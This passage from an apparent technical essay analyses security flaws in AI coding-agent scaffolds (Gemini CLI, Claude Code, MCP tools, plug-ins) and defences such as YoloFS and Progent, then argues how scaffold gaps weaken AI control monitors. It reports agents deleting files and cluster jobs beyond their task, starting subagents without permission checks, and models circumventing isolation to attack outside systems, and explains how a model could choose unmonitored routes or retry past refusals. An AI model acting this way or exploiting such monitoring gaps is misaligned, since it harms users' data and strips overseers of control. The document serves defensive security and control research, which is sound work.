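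Google's Gemini CLI used to trust project folders automatically in such runs. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a public copy of Google's advisory, explains that earlier versions loaded the folder's configuration and environment variables without anyone's approval. If the folder contained a stranger's proposed change, malicious variables in it could run code on the machine doing the review. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, adds that this code ran on the host before the sandbox started, so the sandbox could not contain it. Since version 0.39.1, someone must explicitly trust the folder before Gemini CLI loads those settings.

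The same release made Gemini CLI apply its tool allowlist even in the mode that approves everything automatically. Previously, a user could write an allowlist entry that limited the agent to one harmless shell command, but in that mode Gemini CLI ignored the limit and let the shell run any command. An auto-approve mode should affect only when the agent asks for confirmation, not which commands it can run.

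Google's advisory has the maximum severity score of 10, although it applies only to non-interactive runs. It was published on 24 April 2026, two months before the CVE record, MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), which appeared on 24 June. INCIBE's description of the CVE covers only the configuration fault, but Corgea's *Gemini CLI*, a security vendor's copy of the advisory, lists both faults under the same CVE number. Anyone counting CVEs would have missed both faults during those two months and might then have counted them as one.

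Google adopted the safer defaults even though, as its advisory warns, some workflows that relied on the old treatment of allowlists may fail silently. Refusals in an automatic run may go unnoticed because nobody is watching, which weakens the usual argument that people notice them. Refusing by default works better in these runs if each refusal produces an error that a person will see.

The new trust decision is also fairly crude. Google tells people who process trusted material to mark the folder as trusted, and people who process untrusted material to harden their workflow first and then do the same. Having to mark the folder as trusted gives the owner a reason to think about the risk, but with untrusted material the protection comes from the hardening, which the owner could do badly or skip.

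Cornelißen reports, citing Anthropic's documentation, that Claude Code prompts the user for approval before using a project's MCP servers in an interactive session. In non-interactive runs and sessions started through the Agent SDK, it loads them without prompting. Users can permanently block individual servers, but this denylist doesn't protect them from servers they don't know about.

### Why a tool's description is weak evidence

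An MCP server's tool descriptions help the model decide when to use each tool, but they are a poor basis for judging whether a tool is safe. The server's author usually writes them, and a malicious author can describe a harmful tool as harmless. An honest author may leave out a side effect or forget to update the description after changing the code.

Suppose two servers each offer a tool that looks up a customer's address, with identical names and descriptions. One only reads the database, while the other also sends a copy of each query to a stranger. The scaffold sends both the same arguments and gets the same reply, so a check that uses only this information can't distinguish them. As with misread commands, it would have to refuse both tools to guarantee that it blocks the harmful one.

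A tool's false description can also cause harm through a different tool. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, the description of a documentation search tool includes instructions for publishing an index, which encourage the agent to make an unauthorised call to a privileged tool. Another task uses the description of a music preview tool in a similar way. Someone who examined only the calls to the search or preview tool might find nothing wrong.

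A server's source code is better evidence of what it does than its description. Rashidi describes AgentBound, a system that derives a policy for each MCP server from its code and enforces it with permissions modelled on Android's. This works only if the server runs the code that was examined, which is hard for a user to confirm when the server belongs to another company.

A tool's output can be untrustworthy even when its description is accurate. In one of the benchmark's tasks, an unmodified database tool, working as intended, returned false business records to the agent.

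### Skills and plug-ins that change after review

Skill marketplaces can check a file before listing it, but the skill may tell the agent to fetch further instructions from elsewhere, and its author can replace those after the review. Hoppe describes a June 2026 demonstration in which a security firm's skill passed every marketplace check and the firm then changed the content it linked to. The firm sells security products and had an interest in an impressive result, but the weakness exists whether or not its figures are accurate.

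Users can partly protect themselves by pinning a plug-in, which means specifying one exact version so that later changes can't take effect unnoticed. This works only if the scaffold confirms that it is loading that version. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw in several coding agents that let the owner of a plug-in's repository substitute malicious code for a pinned version, without the user clicking anything. An unenforced pin may be worse than none, because it gives users a reason to stop checking.

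Even when pinning works, users who stay on one version don't get security fixes. For example, according to Google's advisory, the company's automated workflow for Gemini CLI normally downloads the latest release, so most users got the fix automatically, but those who had specified an older version had to update it themselves.

Researchers have paid little attention to this area. Rashidi classified 39 papers on execution security by main subject and found four about MCP and only one about packaging skills and plug-ins.

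### Browsers and subagents

An embedded browser gives an agent another way to read local files, and a path limit on the agent's file tool doesn't necessarily apply to files the browser opens. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) reports browser vulnerabilities in several coding assistants. Some of these vulnerabilities let a single file read a developer's whole disk. Developers who add a browser to a scaffold therefore need to decide separately which local files it may open.

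An agent that is barred from using the network can get around the restriction if it can start a subagent with network access and delegate the work to it. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with more authority uses that authority on behalf of one with less. The simplest safeguard is to give a subagent no permission that its parent lacks.

Inheritance alone isn't enough if agents with different permissions can exchange information. One agent might be allowed to read private files but not use the network, while another has the opposite permissions. If the first can send messages to the second, private data can leave the machine even though each agent stays within its own limits. Rashidi describes a system called SEAgent that addresses such cases by tracking how information moves between agents and tools, so that its rules can depend on where the data came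 from.

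## Designs that enforce more reliably, and what they cost

Patching one misread command or one unguarded route doesn't prevent the next. Some designs remove the conditions that a whole type of failure depends on. For stale approvals, that means rechecking just before the action, or checking and writing in one step. Misread commands, unguarded routes and unlisted tools need other remedies.

### Running only what the check has read

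If a check and a shell can interpret the same text differently, the surest fix is to run the command without a shell. The scaffold parses the text once into a program name and a list of arguments, and checks both. If they pass, it starts the program directly with those same arguments.

This guarantees that the program that starts, and the arguments it receives, are the ones the check approved. It works only if no later component turns the list back into text and the program interprets each argument as the check did. The second condition can fail even without a shell, as it did in the Claude Agent SDK. The design also doesn't restrict what the program does once it is running.

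Without a shell, agents lose conveniences they use heavily, such as feeding one program's output into another. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, Codex wrapped even a simple text replacement in several lines of error handling, and its longest command was 330 characters. Developers could build the common features into the scaffold, but they would have to reimplement each part of the shell correctly.

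The scaffold still has to refuse or escalate any command that it can't reduce to a list, so that no command runs because the parser failed on it. This works only if the parser reports its failures. The parser in Mistral's Vibe produced a wrong answer instead of an error, so a rule to escalate unclear commands would not have helped. The reviewer also needs more information than the command's text. For example, the scaffold can run the command where it can't do lasting damage and show the reviewer what it did.

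### YoloFS: run first, commit later

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS on this idea, in response to the file-misuse reports they had collected. It is a layer in the Linux kernel between the agent's commands and the real files. Suppose an agent builds a project that depends on a malicious outside package. During the build, the package's script tries to read the user's login key and alter a settings file.

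1. YoloFS runs the build with its own view of the disk in place of the real one. The user doesn't have to approve the command.
2. The script tries to read the key. By default, YoloFS asks before anything reads the user's home folder, so it pauses the script and shows the user the path. The user refuses and can make the refusal permanent. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses.
3. The script alters the settings file. YoloFS stores the altered version separately and leaves the original alone, though the agent's programs now see the new version.
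4. When the command ends, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the changes and the refused read.
5. The agent notices the unexpected change, goes back to the previous snapshot and tries a different package.
6. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits or discards them. The real files change only on a commit.

To do this efficiently, YoloFS keeps an entry for each path that has changed. The entry points to a stored copy, to a file elsewhere on the real disk, or to nothing if the agent deleted the file. Renaming a large file therefore changes an entry without copying any data. YoloFS records every change to the entries in a journal and restores a snapshot by replaying the relevant parts. It also keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can see what the agent undid.

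No program inside this view can change a real file before the user commits, whichever command it uses. The agent can't commit its own work, answer its own permission requests or edit the rules, because the kernel recognises programs running inside the view and blocks them from doing these things. A trusted program outside the view, such as an editor extension, also can't start a program the agent has altered until the user commits the change. The drawback is that a developer who follows the project in that editor won't see the agent's progress until then either.

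Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as a code formatter, had a hidden destructive effect. Claude Code on its own went ahead in ten and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, no real files were harmed. The agent noticed and reversed the damage unprompted in eight projects. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job. For example, one deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original.

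The user could still have rejected those three changes, but no users took part, so the tests don't show how many would have. The projects had 10 to 41 lines of code, and reviewing a real session could be much harder. In one of the performance tests, the final commit covered more than 100,000 files.

On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded in 99% with YoloFS and 98% without. With YoloFS, it needed the user 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9, because changes inside the project no longer required permission. Codex, with its own sandbox, also needed the user 0.4 times per task and completed every task. These counts leave out the final review, so YoloFS postpones some of the user's work to the end of the session. The researchers also told the agents to use shell commands in these tasks, so the results are less informative about the scaffold's own file tools.

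The computing overhead is small. Read and write speeds stayed within 2% of those of an ordinary Linux file system. In a test based on real changes to the Linux kernel, the only noticeable delay was 3.5 seconds for the final commit.

YoloFS can't undo everything, though. Once a program has read a password, discarding its changes doesn't make the password secret again, so reads need permission in advance. The file system also can't take back an email or restore a record in a remote database. Sending email and changing remote records need a check on the tool call or a limit on network access.

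### Progent: a policy for each tool call

For actions outside the file system, Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks the name and arguments of every tool call. Its policy is a list of rules. Each rule covers one tool, either allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments, such as a particular recipient. Progent decides on a call as follows:

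- If a forbid rule for that tool matches the arguments, it refuses the call.
- Otherwise, if an allow rule for that tool matches, it allows the call.
- If no rule matches, it refuses.

This default blocks newly added tools and also familiar tools with unfamiliar arguments.

Writing a policy by hand for every task would be impractical, so a language model drafts one from the user's request and revises it as the agent works. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed:

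1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model proposes adding tools to read email, look up the user's Slack account and post there. This expands the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model narrows the posting rule to that one recipient, and Progent applies the change automatically.
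4. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to do so. No rule allows it to send email, so Progent refuses and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

The injection might also fool the model that drafts the policy, which is why a separate program decides whether each revision needs approval. Let A(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. A revised policy *P′* takes effect without approval only if it meets this condition:

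**A(*P′*) ⊆ A(*P*), so every call the new policy allows was already allowed.**

Progent tests the condition with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical statements. The solver looks for a call that *P′* allows and *P* blocks. If the old rule permits payments of up to $100 and the new one permits up to $500, a payment of $200 is such a call, and the revision needs approval. The set of permitted calls therefore cannot grow without approval. Only 6% of revisions in the tests expanded it.

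The guarantee assumes that the user's request is honest, that attackers can only plant text in material the agent reads, and that every tool call goes through Progent. Whether the last assumption holds depends on how Progent is installed. A developer can build it into an agent and cover all the agent's tools. A user can instead place it between a finished product and its MCP servers, but calls to the product's built-in tools then bypass it.

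On AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that when there was no attack, the agent completed 76.3% of tasks with Progent and 79.4% without it. Under attack, it completed more tasks with Progent (61.3%) than without it (54.0%), probably because fewer injections pulled it away from the user's task. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

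The solver contributed little to those figures. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the solver's findings never led to a refusal. The results mainly show that the model wrote good policies. The first policy, without later revisions, reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Attack success fell to zero when a person reviewed the policies, but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, and many users are less careful.

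As with denylists, low attack success against a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Zhan and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against eight injection defences. Progent has held up better so far. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) measured average attack success of 4.2% with standard attacks and 2.6% with an attack designed for Progent. That attack was a single handwritten template, so a more persistent attacker might do better. According to the same paper, Progent also needs extra model calls to write the policy and update it during the task.

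Progent suits tools with narrow, well-defined arguments, such as a payment's recipient and amount. A coding agent's most important tool is often the shell, whose argument is one long string. A Progent rule can match that string against a pattern, but this brings back the problem of misread commands. Progent also can't stop harm that uses only the calls the task requires. For example, a shop could plant text that persuades a shopping agent to choose its product from several valid options.

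### The price of closing the network or the disk

Operating system limits also cover the shell, but many products leave them off. When Zhong and colleagues compared six products in spring 2026, Codex and Cursor ran commands in a sandbox by default, though both offered to rerun a blocked command without it. Users of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot had to turn the sandbox on, and OpenCode had none. One reason to leave such limits off is that they block legitimate work. The table shows how much, giving the share of work checks that each product passed in the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues.

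| Product | Network open | Network isolated | Writing allowed | Read-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 99.1% | 66.4% | 79.4% | 40.6% |
| Claude Code | 93.6% | 65.5% | 75.0% | 37.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 87.3% | 66.4% | 75.0% | 58.9% |
| gptme | 80.0% | 67.3% | 46.1% | 14.4% |
| Qwen Code | 95.5% | 65.5% | 68.9% | 32.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 90.0% | 67.3% | 74.4% | 31.1% |
| All six | 90.9% | 66.4% | 69.8% | 35.8% |

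Network isolation cut attack success from 57.1% to 0.8%, but it also lowered the share of work the agents finished by 24.5 percentage points. Nearly all of the lost work needed the network. Of the 180 checks that weren't about local code, the agents passed 163 with the network open and two with it isolated. Of the 480 checks of local code, they passed 437 with the network open and 436 with it isolated.

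The 24.5 points therefore mostly reflect how many of the benchmark's checks involve the network. Isolation might barely affect a developer whose project already has everything installed, but it could make the whole task fail for one who asks the agent to update outside packages. It also raised the agents' total input from 91 million tokens (the word fragments that models read) to 129 million. Most of the increase came from Qwen Code, perhaps because it kept looking for a way to finish.

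One task shows why it is hard to block attacks without also blocking legitimate work. The agent had to repair a project's list of outside packages, which required downloading them, but installing them ran a hidden script that sent data to an attacker. With isolation on, the attack success rate against Claude Code fell from 100% to zero, but its task completion rate also fell from 96% to 76% because the download failed.

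An allowlist of domains might do better here. If it permitted only the package registry, the download could succeed while the script's message to another server failed. This works only if the permitted site can't itself receive stolen data, and many code-sharing sites can. Rashidi describes a finer control for browser agents, called ceLLMate, which applies its rules to individual web requests. Any lasting change to a website has to reach the site's server through such a request, regardless of what the agent clicked.

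Read-only mode is a much worse trade-off as a permanent setting. It reduced attack success from 8.3% to 0.8% but also reduced finished work by 34.0 percentage points. That amounted to nine harmful effects prevented and 367 work checks lost, 347 of which required the agent to save a change. The mode makes more sense for stages that need no changes, such as planning or reviewing code.

Narrower limits interfered far less with agents' work. Command allowlists reduced finished work by 1.5 points, and denylists raised it by 5.2. About half of the denylists' gain came from two products in which the attack had led agents to copy a secret signing key into a report. Blocking the copy protected the key and kept the report valid. Path limits and tool permissions barely changed the amount of finished work.

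### What the operating system can't see

An operating system limit applies to a file or a connection regardless of what the user asked for. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the harm such a limit can miss. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old backup that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live service. Three of the four products tested deleted the backup.

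There was no attacker in this scenario, and the agent needed permission to delete files in that folder to do its job. A check in the operating system can't distinguish deleting a backup the user wanted gone from deleting one the user wanted to keep. The scaffold also has the user's request and the conversation, so a check there is better able to detect a deletion that goes beyond the task.

Qu and colleagues first ran Claude Code on two versions of each of 76 scenarios, which differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do. With GLM-4.6 as the model, the agent took unrequested actions in 0.0% of runs with the statement and 17.1% without it. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 3.9% and 15.8%.

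Adding a sentence about scope takes almost no effort, but it may help less than these results suggest. The researchers picked the 76 scenarios by hand. When they varied the wording, files and other details across a larger set, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. The model can also ignore the sentence, because nothing enforces it.

The choice of scaffold made a larger difference. On 500 scenarios without an attacker, Sonnet 4.6 took unrequested actions in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex and 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. OpenHands did not finish fewer tasks, though its figures exclude runs that timed out. In a sample of 50 runs that a person rechecked, the automatic judge caught every unrequested action, but about a quarter of its flags were wrong.

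Similar behaviour appears in other benchmarks. *SNARE* (2026) reports unrequested actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks. It generates scenarios designed to provoke these actions, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management runs while appearing to complete their tasks.

A scaffold can't determine intentions that the user hasn't stated. A user who asks an agent to "tidy this folder" hasn't said whether to delete an old backup, so a reviewer, human or model, has to guess or ask. This makes the scaffold a poor place for limits that must never fail, but a good place for questions that depend on the task.

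For the developer who wants a date function corrected and the tests run, the operating system can confine every program to the project folder, and network access can be limited to the package registry. Neither limit depends on what the agent is trying to do. A policy on tool calls can block email and payments, which the task doesn't need, and staging can hold the edits until the developer has seen them. The scaffold's own check can then focus on whether a change to the payroll code has anything to do with dates.

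Little is known about how much protection such a combination adds. Rashidi's review includes five papers on isolation and six on permission systems, but none of them compares the two approaches on a shared benchmark. Zhu and colleagues changed only one mechanism at a time, so they did not measure how the mechanisms work together. A second layer could add much more protection if it stops attacks that the first misses, but it adds little if both stop the same attacks.

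Every layer also depends on someone choosing the right limits. A sandbox will expose a folder of passwords if its owner listed the wrong path, and a model that drafts policies can allow too much as easily as a tired developer can. Even a correct policy may not be enough, since none of the permission systems Rashidi reviewed addresses unrequested actions that the agent's permissions allow. Rashidi proposes replaying Qu and colleagues' recorded runs through a system such as PORTICO, whose permissions expire, to count how many of the unrequested actions it would have stopped.

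## What the failures mean for AI control

Safeguards for AI control often include a monitor that can block an agent's action, end the session or alert a person. Researchers test monitors by showing them records of harmful and harmless actions and counting the mistakes. Whether a good score means good protection depends on the scaffold. The argument for doubting it has three premises:

1. A monitor in the scaffold prevents a harmful action only if the action reaches the monitor, the record it reads is accurate, and its decision governs what runs.
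2. All three conditions have failed in deployed software.
3. A test that gives the monitor complete, accurate records doesn't check any of them.

If these are true, a measured detection rate carries over to real use only when the scaffold works as the test assumed.

The first premise is slightly too strong, because a monitor may flag even an inaccurate record as suspicious, and an alert that comes too late to stop one action can still prevent the next. But a lab can't rely on either of these happening.

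The published flaws support the second premise. Agents changed protected files through a shell that the file rules didn't cover, so those changes never reached the check. Mistral's Vibe misread a command and approved it. Claude Code ran project code before the user had answered the trust prompt, and Gemini CLI ignored its own allowlist in one mode, so in both products the decision didn't control what ran. These flaws were in permission checks, not model-based monitors, but a monitor inside the scaffold relies on the same code to supply its information and enforce its refusals. The flaws show that each condition can fail, but not how often.

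An incident at Anthropic is closer to the central concerns of AI control. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's report on the blog rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging or automatically monitoring this employee's AI use. Old instructions led the agent to start subagents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs from the cluster. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the subagents from skipping the checks.

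On the third premise, people can easily mistake a test of one part of a system for a test of the whole. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic amended it to clarify that red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, had covered only one key component of its monitoring system. Rashidi describes a similar limit in research on the Open Agent Passport, which enforces a policy before each tool call. A strict policy cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0%, but the Passport's developers note that this result assumes nobody has compromised the enforcement framework.

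Researchers have paid little attention to whether the records are accurate. Zhang and colleagues left the integrity of audit logs out of their study of OpenClaw, and only one of the 39 papers in Rashidi's review is mainly about tracing and auditing what an agent did.

### How missed actions add up

A simple formula combines the scaffold's failures with the monitor's own mistakes. Let *c* be coverage, the share of harmful actions that reach the monitor. Let *f* be the share of those that the scaffold records accurately, and *m* the share of accurately recorded actions that the monitor wrongly passes. Then:

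**Share missed = (1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *f*) + *cfm***

Suppose agents attempt 10,000 harmful actions, with *c* = 0.98, *f* = 0.99 and *m* = 0.05:

- 200 never reach the monitor.
- Of the 9,800 that do, 98 have an inaccurate record.
- Of the 9,702 with an accurate record, the monitor misses about 485.

The total is 783, or 7.8%, although a test of the monitor alone would report a miss rate of 5%.

A monitor with a 1% miss rate would miss 97 of the accurately recorded actions instead of 485, which would lower the total miss rate to 4.0%. The test would show a fivefold improvement, but the total number of missed actions would only about halve. Even a perfect monitor would leave 298 actions undetected, so no monitor can get the total miss rate below 3.0%.

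Improving the monitor first still makes sense in this example, because perfect coverage with the original monitor would reduce the total only from 7.8% to 6.0%. But once the monitor's miss rate is down to 1%, the scaffold causes three quarters of the remaining misses.

These figures are illustrative, because studies of scaffolds have mostly counted flaws and successful attacks instead of measuring coverage and fidelity. The formula is also too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every inaccurately recorded action as missed. If the monitor caught half of those actions, the total would fall from 7.8% to 7.3%.

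It is too optimistic in another respect, because it leaves out the third condition. A flagged action can still go ahead. If *e* is the share of flagged actions that the scaffold stops in time, the overall share that goes ahead is 1 − *cf*(1 − *m*)*e*. With *e* = 0.95, this is 12.4%.

### Coverage inside a laboratory

Coverage can be low by design as well as by accident. According to rud.is's summary, the August report gives sampling rates for Anthropic's two offline monitors, which review internal traffic after the fact. One reads only the model's output, and the other also reads the prompt.

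| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent scaffolds | Output only | 100% |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding scaffolds | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
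| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The monitor with the widest coverage of agent scaffolds does not receive the prompt, which can contain the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls. Without these, it can be hard to tell an ordinary deletion from a harmful one. About half of the text from agent scaffolds reaches the other monitor, which receives more context, at some point. This arrangement trades some detail for wider coverage, presumably because having a strong model read everything in full would be expensive.

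A permanent gap in monitoring is worse than a low sampling rate that misses the same share of calls. If a monitor samples 25% of tool calls independently, the chance that it reads at least one of ten harmful calls is 94%. At 0.2%, the chance is only 2%, but the agent still can't know which calls the monitor will read. If the agent uses a route that the monitor never covers, the chance is zero no matter how many harmful calls it makes.

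Anthropic has widened its monitoring since the period the report covers. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, the company says offline monitoring now covers most other internal use of its frontier agents. It also acknowledges that its earlier work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations, occasionally in real time, but had mostly run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A coverage figure for internal coding agents would not have included those evaluations.

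### Why averages understate a deliberate adversary

In the worked example, 98% coverage is an average over many actions. An agent that makes mistakes at random will usually make them where the monitor can see them. But a model that is trying to cause harm can choose an uncovered route if it knows of one, so the monitor may see almost none of its harmful actions. If the model sent half of its harmful actions through such a route and the monitor missed 7.8% of the rest, which is the average miss rate, the monitor would miss about 54% in total.

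The average also gives every action equal weight. The 2% of actions that don't reach the monitor might all be harmless file changes, or they might include the only command that can copy a secret off the machine. Missing that command could matter more than missing thousands of other actions.

Letting an agent retry after a refusal makes a monitor's misses more dangerous. Suppose an agent needs only one harmful action to get through, and the scaffold refuses each one the monitor catches. If the monitor has a 7.8% chance of missing each attempt, and attempts are independent, the agent has a 56% chance of succeeding within ten tries. An agent that learned from each refusal would do better than that. If the first detection instead ends the session and alerts someone, the agent's chance stays at 7.8%. Anthropic adopted this stricter response for a new classifier that monitors for models trying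 to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

On the other hand, a gap helps the model only if the model can find it. A monitor that covers the search could catch the model looking, and a model with no prior knowledge might make a mistake early. But many scaffolds have public source code and documentation, which could be in a model's training data. rud.is reports that Anthropic's monitoring can be disabled in simple ways, and that the company left the details out of the public report to keep them out of search indexes and training data. That precaution makes sense only if a model's knowledge of its monitors affects how well they work.

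### Outside attackers and the model itself

Most security advisories describe attacks by outsiders, while AI control is concerned with the model itself, so one could object to using the advisories in this argument.

| | Outsider | Model that is trying to cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| How the attack starts | With a malicious file, web page, tool or project | With a tool call that the model chooses |
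| Main obstacle | Often has to steer the model | Doesn't have to deceive itself |
| Knowledge | Public code and documentation, usually not the session | The session, including error messages and refusals |
| Further attempts | Often limited to what the attacker prepared | Possible after each refusal, unless the session ends |
| Earliest opportunity | When the scaffold starts and loads a project | After the scaffold first calls the model |

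Some of the evidence is not relevant to AI control. For example, neither the Claude Agent SDK flaw nor the credential leak in Claude Code depended on the model choosing a harmful tool call, so counting all agent advisories would overstate how many flaws a misbehaving model could use.

Either attacker can exploit other flaws, such as a check that misreads a command or a shell that can change a file the editing tool can't. The scaffold receives the same tool call whether an injected instruction or the model's own aims prompted it. The model may be in a better position than an outsider, since it doesn't need to get an instruction past its own training and can adjust its next call based on the last result.

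The advisories also leave out risks that matter for control. A model can misuse access that the scaffold correctly gives it, and a vendor may have nothing to fix because no software has malfunctioned. A company may run the same model in thousands of sessions, so a harmful tendency could appear in many of them at once, whereas an outside attacker has to reach each target.

The research organisation METR examined this second threat in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It studied agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to their most capable internal models. Its later *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without people knowing. This doesn't mean that any agent had done so.

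Incidents in the following months made the threat less hypothetical. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models in internal cybersecurity evaluations circumvented controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised outside systems. The UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs a model took unauthorised action against real targets. The Institute deliberately gave the models internet access, so those runs are evidence about what models may do but not about whether monitors work. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the recent incidents.

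Such incidents are more likely in these evaluations than in ordinary work because the companies had reduced the models' safeguards and, as Anthropic points out, such tests reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles. Anthropic attributes its own incidents partly to models recklessly pursuing a narrow task, and partly to reasoning that let them keep believing real systems were simulated. Neither cause requires a long-term plan to do harm. A monitor has to stop the resulting action whatever the motive, although a model that hides its intentions would be harder to detect.

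### Monitors that understand the task

Many of the failed checks were simple filters, whereas a language model can judge whether an action fits the user's request. Using one as the monitor lowers the miss rate. It also helps with some inaccurate records, because a capable model may flag a description that doesn't fit the rest of the session.

How much monitoring helps depends partly on the agent and monitor models. METR gave agents a hidden task alongside their main one and asked another model to review their actions. Its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February found that detection accuracy varied with the relative strength of the agent and the monitor. A detection rate measured against one agent may therefore not apply to its successor, even if the scaffold hasn't changed.

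A monitor with better judgment still can't evaluate an action that the scaffold never sent to it, and it can't always infer a detail that the record leaves out. When a detail is missing, giving the monitor access to the files and the agent's earlier actions would help more than using a stronger model.

Some laboratories also let monitors read the model's reasoning, which can reveal its aim before its actions do. This helps only if the reasoning reflects what the model is actually doing. Anthropic tries to avoid training on this reasoning because that might teach a model to hide it, but the company found that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its training runs. It traced the problem to several misconfigurations and has since added technical safeguards. This fault in the training software could have affected how well a monitor works even if the scaffold had passed on all of the model's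 reasoning.

A correct judgment also needs to lead to action. Anthropic's automated systems flagged flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so some flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The same can happen with any monitor that passes its decisions to a person, though these systems weren't watching an agent's tool calls. rud.is reports that Anthropic's review pipeline narrows its internal traffic to about 50 agent sessions a week for researchers to read. A monitor that flags far more than people can read may prevent little, even if its detection rate is excellent.

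### Laboratories that restrict their tools

A laboratory has more control over its own agents than a software company has over its customers' agents. It can choose one scaffold, remove unnecessary tools, forbid unreviewed extensions and run everything in a sandbox. This leaves fewer routes, so each is easier to check. A default-deny network limit enforced outside the scaffold can stop data from leaving even when the monitor misses the command to send it.

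Limiting an agent's access is probably the best answer to the argument, because it reduces the harm a missed action can do and doesn't require a perfect monitor. Anthropic has moved in this direction by blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and reducing the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems. If an agent can only read a folder and write a report, most of the shell flaws in products such as Claude Code are irrelevant.

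But many of a lab's agents need broader access to write software, run experiments and manage computing jobs. The agent that deleted the cluster jobs was doing a real task for an employee, with access that someone had presumably judged necessary. Anthropic is now building controls to prevent staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, so company policy alone evidently hadn't kept every agent in the intended scaffold.

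The restrictions can also fail without anyone breaking them. In the incidents Anthropic reported on 30 July, models reached the internet because a third party had misconfigured a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. When it reviewed its own recent evaluations, it found misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. It found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources.

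Restricting an agent's tools changes the conditions a monitor needs to protect a system, but someone still has to confirm that those conditions hold. A laboratory that can show its sandbox blocks all outside connections can rely less on the monitor. If it only assumes this, it may monitor too little because it thinks the remaining routes are harmless.

### Review after the event

Monitoring can be useful even when it doesn't block an action. Later review can find harm that a real-time check missed and help people undo it and prevent a repeat. Anthropic listed several forms of such monitoring in its February 2026 Risk Report: informal monitoring by staff during normal use, automated review of Claude Code sessions, review of proposed code changes, and security monitoring.

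How much a second layer adds depends largely on where it gets its information. In the earlier example, the first monitor misses 7.8% of harmful actions. A later review that catches 80% of the harmful actions that its records show correctly would cut that share to 1.6% if it used independent, accurate records of every action. If it used the same scaffold log as the first monitor, it would cut the share only to 4.0%, because it couldn't catch actions that the log omitted or recorded wrongly.

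From May 2025 to April 2026, according to rud.is, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking dangerous biology requests did not run on traffic from companies that supply human feedback. The same setting that disabled the classifiers also stopped the system from logging what they would have flagged. During this time, about 50,000 people, vetted only by those companies, had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models.

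Anthropic still had transcripts of some of the traffic and later ran another classifier over them. That review flagged 62 transcripts that weren't part of deliberate testing and found no evidence of concerning misuse. This wasn't an agent scaffold, but it illustrates both sides of the objection. The transcripts survived the fault that switched off the flags, so Anthropic could review them later, but nobody noticed for almost a year that the first layer was missing.

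Some harm can't be undone after a review finds it. For example, nobody can reliably recover a stolen copy of a model's weights. Offline review is therefore more useful for learning about a model's behaviour and catching long-running activity than for preventing a single irreversible action. Preventing one requires deciding whether to allow the tool call before it runs.

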